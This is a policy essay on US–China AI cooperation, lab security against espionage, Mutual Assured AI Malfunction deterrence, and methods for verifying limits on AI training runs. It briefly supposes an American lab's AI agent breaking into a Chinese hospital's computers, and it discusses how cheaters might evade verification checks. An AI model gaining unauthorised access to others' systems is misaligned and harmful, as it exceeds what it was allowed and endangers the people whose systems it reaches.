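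From 1994, American and Chinese weapons laboratories cooperated on something less sensitive, exchanging methods for guarding and tracking nuclear material. In 1999 a congressional committee accused China of stealing designs for America's most advanced warheads, and the exchange ended. The accusation was probably not the only cause, since American aircraft also bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade that May. Cooperation on nuclear security later resumed, and in 2016 a jointly developed training centre opened in Beijing.

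A similar exchange with Russia also began in 1994 and continued until the mid-2000s, despite two major spy scandals. In early 1994 the FBI arrested Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who had sold secrets to Moscow, and in 2001 it arrested one of its own agents, Robert Hanssen, for the same crime. America badly wanted to keep Russian nuclear material away from terrorists after the Soviet collapse, and neither spy had worked at the weapons laboratories. In the Chinese case, the alleged theft involved the laboratories that were hosting the exchange.

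The three cases are evidence against the claim that spying always rules out cooperation on safety, though they are too few to establish a rule. They suggest that cooperation is most at risk when people think spies are using it to gain access. If the same holds for AI, one Chinese spy in a joint safety project would damage cooperation more than millions of distillation requests from ordinary customer accounts.

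### What rivals can tell each other

Whether rivals can share AI safety work depends on what the work reveals. Bucknall and colleagues consider four dangers of joint research: it might make AI more capable in general, help the rival more than the leader, expose other national secrets, or let a partner tamper with shared systems. They conclude that common protocols, and research on ways to check claims about AI systems, are easier to share than computing infrastructure or evaluation methods. These conclusions are judgements rather than measurements, and none of the institutions behind the paper is Chinese, so Chinese officials might disagree about which work can be shared.

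Incident reports are among the easier topics for cooperation. If an American lab's AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, a useful warning would need to include which systems the agent had reached and how to shut it out, but not how the lab had trained it. China would still learn something from the warning about what an unreleased model can do, but the break-in would already have revealed much of that. The two countries would first have to agree on what counts as an incident and how serious it must be before they report it.

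Some evaluation methods are safer to share with a rival than others. Countries could safely compare ways of checking whether a model has already seen the test questions or gives biased answers. Sharing tests of dangerous abilities is riskier. Evaluators often try to get the best performance a model is capable of, and the techniques they use can also make it more useful. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks. Anyone trying to build a hacking model could also use a test of hacking ability to measure their progress, and the test may reveal which of a country's own systems are vulnerable.

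The hardest topic is safety research that directly raises capability, as reinforcement learning from human feedback does. If an American lab found an improved version of that method, preserving the American lead would be a reason to keep it secret. But if China was about to build a powerful system without it, Americans might be safer if China had the method, just as they were safer if Soviet bombs had locks. The choice depends on how much the method would speed up the rival and how much danger it would remove, and a lab can't easily measure either.

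Rivals could also cooperate on security itself. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that countries could develop common standards for protecting model weights, including designs for sealed hardware, while each kept its own arrangements secret. Countries already agree on encryption standards in this way. The proliferation argument gives America a reason to want this, because a terrorist who steals a Chinese model is as dangerous as one who steals an American model. But better standards would also keep out American spies, so an intelligence agency that hopes to copy Chinese models might oppose the idea.

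### From the distillation advisory to Shenzhen

The first talks on AI between the American and Chinese governments, held in Switzerland in 2024, went badly. The large American team hoped to discuss the dangers of advanced AI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), citing four attendees, the Chinese side treated the danger of runaway AI as almost theoretical and steered the talks to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". Even so, the two countries agreed that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

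The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until spring 2026, when the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments. The two governments then began quiet discussions about an emergency channel. If the objection is right, a serious accusation of theft would end such discussions.

On September 8, American agencies called Chinese companies' distillation "aggressive, malicious, and targeted", as quoted in Kelley (2026), *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*. China rejected the accusation the next day. Less than two weeks later, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges" between the two governments' teams during trade consultations. On September 25, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting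 incidents.

The two governments published separate texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. They are almost identical, except that the American text refers to "super intelligence" where the Chinese one refers to AI. Neither defines what counts as an incident.

Experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected a narrow arrangement. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, thought a likely reason for an alert would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in the other country. But each government would first need to make its AI companies report serious incidents. This is an obstacle for the United States, where Clayton's task force is still considering mandatory reports. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September summit might already have achieved nearly as much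 as relations allow. In his view, cooperation is harder because China is close enough to the lead to believe it can catch up.

In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described somewhat broader plans, saying he expected the countries to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That could mean harmless advice about making tests reliable, or the more sensitive methods for drawing out a model's full abilities. On November 17, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

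Another spying allegation arose before the leaders met again. Nvidia's chief executive resigned over his relationship with a woman whom American intelligence believes is a Chinese spy. Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe company secrets or national security had been compromised. China's foreign ministry called the spying accusations "groundless" and "a smear".

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19 anyway. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. This agreement goes further than the 2024 one, which covered only nuclear weapons, but neither side has published details of how it would work. As of November 21, there was also no public sign of the separate dialogue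 session due that month.

These events are good evidence against the strongest version of the objection. America accused Chinese companies of large-scale copying, and 17 days later the two governments still agreed to talk. A weaker version could still be true, because nobody knows how much more they might have agreed on without the accusations. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) quotes Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese scholar of Chinese politics, who thinks Beijing's aim was to "keep dragging things out and keep talking". If he is right, China finds the talks useful but may not want a joint answer to AI risk.

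The agencies published an accusation, but the labs went on selling access to their models and employing foreign researchers, so the events also don't show how a lockdown would affect cooperation. Vetting those researchers strictly, or keeping them away from foreign colleagues, might affect it in ways that a public accusation doesn't.

### How it looks from China

China also guards against a rival exploiting its AI researchers. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials worried that travellers might reveal confidential information or that America might detain them to gain leverage in negotiations. According to the newspaper, this was guidance rather than a formal ban, but people who did travel had to report their plans in advance and describe their meetings afterwards.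 The report relied on unnamed sources, so it is unclear how widely the authorities apply these rules.

China's travel restrictions on its AI researchers resemble the travel rules at RAND's ISL4. They reduce contact regardless of what American labs do, so an American lab that relaxed its own rules might still find that the Chinese researchers it wanted to meet couldn't come. This weakens the claim that an American lockdown would be the main obstacle to cooperation, though American restrictions could still give Chinese officials a reason to tighten theirs.

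Chinese officials have publicly complained mostly about chips and accusations. On November 16 the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). He Weiwen, a Chinese trade expert quoted in the article, wants the United States to take concrete steps to address the "negative factors" it has introduced. On November 19, as a new American chip rule took effect, Xi told Trump that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control.

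Global Times is a state outlet, so the article shows the position that China wants to present. That position still combines anger about chips with willingness to discuss safety, and the Geneva talks suggest that the anger can get in the way of the discussion. Chip controls stop China from buying something it wants, whereas securing model weights stops it from taking something it had no right to. Chinese officials would find it hard to object to that security without appearing to admit that they want to steal the weights.

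### Whether a secure state can afford to talk

Supporters of stronger security can reply that it makes cooperation easier, because a state that has secured its most valuable secrets can invite people in without having to treat every visitor as a possible spy. Belfield wants both stricter physical, cyber and personnel security for frontier developers and an international AI agency. He includes "Agreements with adversaries" as the last phase of his plan for a project among allies.

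Arms control offers some support for this reply. The Open Skies Treaty let countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution. The country being observed could inspect the aircraft before the flight or supply one of its own. Governments could accept foreign observers more easily because they controlled what the observers could see.

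A simple calculation shows when the reply works. A joint safety project is worth *B* to a country if the rival takes part sincerely, which happens with probability *r*. The project also leaks a secret worth *C* with probability *v*. The country should take part if *rB* is greater than *vC*, or

*r*/*v* > *C*/*B*.

Suppose the secret is worth twice as much as the project, so the project is worthwhile only if *r* is more than twice *v*. If *r* is 60 percent and *v* is 40 percent, the country should stay out. If better security cuts *v* to 10 percent but offends the rival enough to lower *r* to 40 percent, the project becomes worthwhile. If the rival takes so much offence that *r* falls to 15 percent, the country should still stay out.

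The value of security therefore depends on what the countries want to do together. A channel that officials run for reporting AI incidents is unlikely to leak a training recipe, so locking down the labs does little to make it safer and might make the other side less willing to use it. Joint experiments on advanced models carry a much higher risk of leaks, and good security could make them safe enough to run. But a lab at the top security levels might refuse foreign researchers any access to those models, which would rule out the experiments.

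Security can also make a country less interested in talking, because a government that believes nobody can steal its models may feel sure of staying ahead and see less need for an agreement. Security also can't protect secrets that cooperation would require a country to share. The Clinton administration refused to help China with nuclear locks, and the explanation China had asked for would have revealed secrets however well the weapons were guarded.

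### Words, people and files

The objection treats hostile language, restrictions on staff and locks on data as one policy, but they could affect cooperation in different ways.

| | Incident warnings | Shared standards | Joint research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hostile rhetoric | Officials may suspect a trick | Politicians find an agreement harder to defend | Partners come under suspicion |
| Limits on people | Little effect if officials run the channel | Fewer experts can take part | May stop it completely |
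| Protection of files | Little effect | Little effect, and a possible topic | Restricts work on the newest models |

Hostile rhetoric affects every kind of cooperation without protecting any secrets. A government can have server rooms secured without presenting a whole country as an enemy. It can also change its tone quickly, as Trump's friendliness in Shenzhen showed. But public opinion may take longer to change, and legislators who have spent years warning about China may block an agreement that a president wants.

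Restrictions on people do the most damage to joint research because much of it depends on informal contact. Bucknall and colleagues report that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. Much of the joint work uses public models and is published, so it reveals little that a lab needs to guard. A rule that treated all contact with Chinese colleagues as suspicious would still put this work at risk.

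Protecting files seems to do the least harm to cooperation. An American official can discuss what counts as an AI incident with a Chinese counterpart however tightly the model weights are guarded. The exception is a lockdown so extreme that it hides whether a dangerous model exists, which would give China reason to fear the worst.

A lab could avoid some of the harm by publishing a list of topics that its safety researchers may discuss with anyone, such as definitions of incidents and the reliability of tests, and letting them attend meetings on those topics without special permission. Staff who know the most sensitive training methods could skip these meetings. Researchers would still need to trust that the lab, or a later government, wouldn't treat an approved conversation as evidence against them.

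## Deterrence and verification when rivals cannot see inside

A government that fears a rival's superintelligence may hold back from racing because it expects the rival to sabotage any project that goes too far, or the two governments may agree on a limit and check that both keep to it. Either way, each needs to know roughly what the other is building, and securing labs against espionage makes that harder to find out. How much harder depends on what each side has to see.

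### Why states rarely agree to limit weapons

States seldom limit their weapons, even when an agreement would save both sides money. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states refuse inspections because inspectors learn too much. Someone who checks a military base for banned weapons also learns how to attack the base. Without inspections, each side fears that the other will cheat in secret, which is the usual explanation for why agreements are rare.

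For a deal to work, monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating (the *transparency requirement*) without giving the monitoring side such an advantage that it would rather attack or build up its own forces (the *security requirement*). Sometimes no level of openness meets both requirements, so no deal is possible. Coe and Vaynman call this conflict the *transparency–security trade-off*.

They work out how much monitoring a deal needs. A cheating state pays *k* to try to build a weapon and succeeds with probability λ. Success is worth *G* more to it than being caught. If the attempt fails, the other side notices it with probability τ. The deal saves the two states *S* in total, which is the most that a cheat can lose. Leaving out the discount on future gains, the deal holds if

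(λ + τ(1 − λ))*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

With invented values of *S* = 4, *G* = 10 and *k* = 0.4, the other side must notice at least 25 percent of failed attempts if the chance of success is 20 percent, and at least 83 percent if it is 40 percent. A technology that allows sudden breakthroughs therefore needs much closer monitoring, which makes agreements on AI harder to sustain.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces, because spies could count warships without inspectors. Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses. Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because it thought the United States would use them to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Other countries took this as a sign of guilt, which helped bring about the 2003 war. An AI lab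 that turned inspectors away to protect a training recipe could also look guilty.

Inspectors can most easily verify an arms agreement without exposing other secrets when the restricted objects are large, look nothing like civilian goods and sit far from those secrets. AI fails most of these conditions. A frontier data centre is easy to see, but the same chips can serve customers or train a new model, and the weights and training methods are in the same building. Tighter security keeps out spies, so a rival needs more cooperation to be sure that nobody is cheating. But if the lab guards its weights well, an inspector in the building can take less away.

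### Threatening to disable a rival's project

Deterrence doesn't need an agreement. Katzke and Futerman see an attack on the leading project as a danger of racing, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of sabotage can keep the peace. If each side expects sabotage, neither should rush for dominance. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, which relies on retaliation after an attack. Under MAIM, a state would instead disable a rival's project before it is finished.

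Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of escalation that starts with espionage and continues through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres to wider hostilities. Spying is part of the design because a state has to notice a dangerous project before it can threaten it. They expect the threat to give states leverage to demand inspections later.

*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that labs protect model weights from terrorists and other rogue actors. But it argues that security against a superpower is implausible and that pursuing it would raise the risk of escalation. It therefore accepts the proliferation argument for security and rejects much of the lead argument. A lab that followed its advice would aim for the middle of RAND's scale, short of SL5.

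Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, advise states not to harden AI projects against sabotage in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. They want rival projects to stay "visible and vulnerable to each other". *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects could resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of a missile strike would be left to deter them, which would be dangerously unstable.

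Protections against theft and sabotage overlap only partly. A hardware limit on outgoing data stops a thief from copying the weights but doesn't protect the power lines. An isolated network protects against both threats, because an attacker who can't get in can't copy the weights or corrupt a training run. An SL5 site would therefore rule out several of the milder options on the escalation ladder, but it could still be struck from the air.

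### Whether anyone would notice in time

Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states can see enough of their rivals' progress for MAIM to work. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he points out that chips and data centres are poor guides to progress, since a better algorithm may matter more. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A breakthrough might also happen too fast for spies to report it, or at one of many scattered sites. A spy who learns enough to judge a rival's progress may also learn enough to copy it, so monitoring is hard to tell apart from theft. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also argues that great powers may not recognise the critical threshold before a rival crosses it.

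Failing to detect that a rival has fully automated its AI research, or wrongly concluding that it has, could be disastrous, and a lockdown makes both mistakes more likely. In an invented example, there is a 5 percent chance that the rival has done so, and spies raise the alarm in 80 percent of cases where it has and 10 percent where it hasn't. An alarm is then right about 30 percent of the time. If a lockdown changes the spies' rates to 50 and 20 percent, an alarm is right only about 12 percent of the time, and the spies miss half of the real cases.

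The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt to frontier AI development, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the plan is circular. States need transparency to know when to carry out a threat, but they are supposed to get that transparency by making the threat. Fully automated research is also a poor red line because labs approach it gradually and no single step clearly crosses it. MIRI doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project, since developers can restore an earlier saved copy of a model. Even Stuxnet, the attack on Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have.

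Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, add that a state loses about as much by stopping its own project as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well continue and hope the attack fails.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They say that in most projections automated research takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves rivals time to act. They also think vague red lines can work. American generals have threatened a nuclear response to sufficiently destructive cyberattacks without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested the threat. Against Rehman, they argue that sabotage that starts small and escalates would still slow a determined rival and force it to spend resources on defence.

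The reply about visibility is fair, but it doesn't answer the objection to a lockdown. Espionage avoids MIRI's circularity problem because states can start monitoring before anyone agrees to inspections, but this works only while labs are easy to spy on. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves call security at most labs "remarkably lax". If the leading labs reached SL5 before their governments had agreed on another way to monitor them, states would lose the main source of information that deterrence depends on.

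MIRI would move the red lines to something easier to see, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. A government can watch for those from outside, so a lab could keep its research secret. But the threat would also hold back AI development that wasn't dangerous.

Researchers at RAND have proposed making rivals less vulnerable. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the wider AI ecosystem more resilient, drawing on what stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. Strong security fits this approach much better than it fits MAIM. Nuclear submarines helped keep the peace partly because nobody could find them all, so neither side could win by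 striking first. The analogy is limited because an AI project, unlike a submarine's missiles, can improve while hidden and might eventually give its owner a way to defeat the other side's forces.

### What inspectors could learn about a training run

Governments have not yet agreed on any limit on AI training, but researchers have designed ways to verify compliance with one. The RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task in two. Inspectors must confirm that the lab described its declared computing accurately, and that nobody did large amounts of undeclared computing elsewhere.

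The table covers the main methods. The last column is a judgement based on the draft SL5 Standard, because no frontier lab has an SL5 site where the methods could be tried.

| Method | What the inspector learns | What could leak | Could an SL5 site allow it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counting chips | How much computing the site could do | The site's size and equipment | Yes, especially if the count begins at the factory |
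| Metering power | Roughly how hard the chips worked | Little from hourly totals; perhaps details of the model from very fine readings | Yes, for hourly totals |
| Chips that report their workload | Whether they ran the declared code | Potentially everything, if the reporting feature has a flaw | Only if both sides can vet the chip |
| Taps on the network between chips | Whether traffic matches the declared work | Weights and training methods | Only if the raw data stays inside |
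| Resident inspectors | What they see and hear | Conversations, screens and the site's defences | In outer areas, but hardly beside the weights |
| A neutral facility | The result of an agreed test | Everything the lab brings there, if one side corrupts the machines | Probably only as a small shared cluster inside the site |

Counting chips is practical because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and that only three companies make the fast memory those processors need. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a registered site without learning anything about the models it trains.

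Power readings also fit easily through an SL5 site's restricted connection, because a four-byte total sent every hour adds up to about 35 kilobytes a year. But power use shows only roughly how much computing took place, and not what it was for.

The chips themselves could provide more information. Belfield describes a proposal to send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run, though the auditor learns only whether it is in use. More ambitious designs would record the chip's activity for confidential analysis. Baker and colleagues think such features could provide the most complete information, but nobody has solved all the technical problems, and each government would have to trust chips that a rival's companies might have designed. Several of these features, such as a start-up check that blocks unapproved software,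 also protect against thieves, so money spent on security could pay for part of the verification too.

Baker and colleagues suggest using network taps and power sensors for chips that lack trustworthy features. Both sides would have to examine the devices, because the host would fear a hidden transmitter and the inspector would fear a device that always reported compliance. The analysis would run on a *trusted cluster*, a small group of computers that both sides can physically secure.

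Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include on-site inspectors. The one by Harack and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also includes cameras, chip-based checks, surprise inspections and interviews. On-site inspection is the easiest method to start with, but it is harder than any other to combine with a lockdown. An escorted inspector could count machines while the screens were off, but a permanent foreign presence near the weights would break several of the rules that define SL5.

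Interviews and whistleblower programs need no new technology, so governments could introduce them quickly. But in a compartmentalized lab, few employees know enough to recognise a violation, and the threat of prison may keep those few quiet. A secure lab could take part only if the law let its staff report breaches of the agreement, and nothing else, to the inspectors.

A complete halt is the easiest thing to verify, because inspectors can confirm that a site has no power without learning how anyone trains models. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a shutdown as the last resort when other checks leave doubts. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that switching chips off could cause large losses, since they may also be running valuable or critical services. A government that wants to keep those services running has to let inspectors learn more.

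### Proving that a run stayed under the limit

For example, an agreement might cap any single training run at 10^26 operations, and a lab might declare that it trained a model on 20,000 chips for 90 days. If each chip can perform at most 10^15 operations a second, the site could have performed about 1.6 × 10^26 in that time, which is over the limit. The lab might say the chips averaged 40 percent of their maximum, or about 6.2 × 10^25 operations in all, but counting the chips can't show whether that is true.

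During training, the lab divides the run into 1,000 segments and saves a copy of the model at the end of each. It gives the inspectors a *cryptographic hash* of every saved copy and of the data and code. A hash is a short string calculated from a file. It changes if the file changes, but nobody can reconstruct the file from it. The hashes give the inspectors a record that the lab can't secretly alter, without revealing the training method.

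The inspectors then choose 30 segments at random. A trusted cluster inside the lab's building repeats each one from its starting copy, checks that the hashes match the files, and compares the result with the next copy. The inspectors receive the number of operations each segment took and whether it passed. If the lab had faked a tenth of the segments, the chance of catching at least one would be about 96 percent. The work would take a cluster of 1,000 chips about 54 days.

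That shows the declared training took place, but the lab could have done extra work on the same chips. To break the limit, it would have had to run them at an average of 64 percent of their maximum. The inspectors therefore compare the power readings with what a 40 percent load should have used. An estimate of the computing accurate to within 20 percent would reveal the difference. The same estimate wouldn't be accurate enough if the lab had declared 9.5 × 10^25 operations, so an agreement might require labs to stay well below the limit.

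The foreign government learns the number of chips, the dates and the approximate amount of computing, while the training recipe stays in the building. But the trusted cluster needs the whole recipe and a copy of the weights, which makes it an excellent target for a spy. Both sides would have to guard it, and the lab would want to destroy the cluster's storage after the check instead of letting the inspectors take it home. *Zero-knowledge proofs*, which prove a claim mathematically without revealing the information behind it, could in theory remove that risk, but according to Baker and colleagues, the existing ones expose the model's architecture.

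Parts of this procedure don't yet work reliably. Baker and colleagues say it is still an unsolved problem to detect data and code made to fool a partial re-run, or to predict how much power a given workload should use. They expect cheaters to be able to evade the technical checks until research makes substantial progress.

The cap also limits operations rather than what the finished model can do, so a lab with a much better secret method could build a far more dangerous model within the limit. The trusted cluster could guard against this by also testing the finished model, provided the two governments agreed on the tests.

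### Hidden chips and stolen models

Inspectors can check only the sites they know about. Koopmanschap and Barten think verification will fail first at finding hidden chips. Epoch AI looked only for large data centres and has found those that hold about 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It has also traced 15.7 million chips to their owners. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre that uses more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones.

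If algorithms keep improving about threefold a year, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today will need about 3,700 in three years, well below what satellites can reliably find. Cheaters might also link several small sites. Keeping algorithmic insights secret could therefore make an agreement enforceable for longer, because people outside it would need more time to learn to use fewer chips. The governments would still have to tell the inspectors, in confidence, when the cap needed lowering.

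Protecting the weights matters even more, because training limits are measured in operations and copying a file takes almost none. If the United States and China agreed to stop at their present models, a country that stole the better one would gain the results of the other's training without breaking a limit that inspectors could check. A criminal group or a government outside the agreement could train a stolen model further, or run it on a few hundred chips, too few for most monitoring to detect. Secure weights are therefore as necessary under an agreement to stop or slow down as they are in a race.

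Governments could write security rules into the agreement. Baker and colleagues suggest that chip features and network taps might also verify such rules, such as a requirement that every copy of a model be encrypted and can be decrypted only on monitored chips. Under Belfield's plan, companies would have to accept oversight that includes the security of their model weights before they could acquire enough advanced chips for frontier training. Countries that didn't comply with international safeguards couldn't import those chips at all.

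### What can stay secret

Weights, training data and algorithmic insights can stay secret as long as inspectors receive only hashes, totals and the results of agreed tests. The details of a site's defences can also stay secret, since inspectors don't need to know when the guards change or which alarms cover which doors.

Verification requires governments to disclose their large data centres, the number and ownership of their chips, and their power use. Rivals can't distinguish a government that hides these to protect itself from one that is cheating, as happened with Iraq. Some employees must also be free to speak to inspectors.

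Secrecy about a model's capabilities causes the most trouble. An agreement that limits chips or operations can work without that information, but Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) can't, because a rival has to judge how close a project is to automating AI research. A lab could share the results of a few agreed tests, but they would also show the rival how far behind it was. Hardware limits avoid this problem, which is a good reason to use them wherever possible.

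Labs could more easily allow such checks if they planned for them while designing an SL5 site. At that stage, it would cost little to add power meters that both sides can examine, a room for a trusted cluster, and a route for inspectors that avoids the weights. Adding them to a finished building might require opening the shielding and recertifying the whole site.
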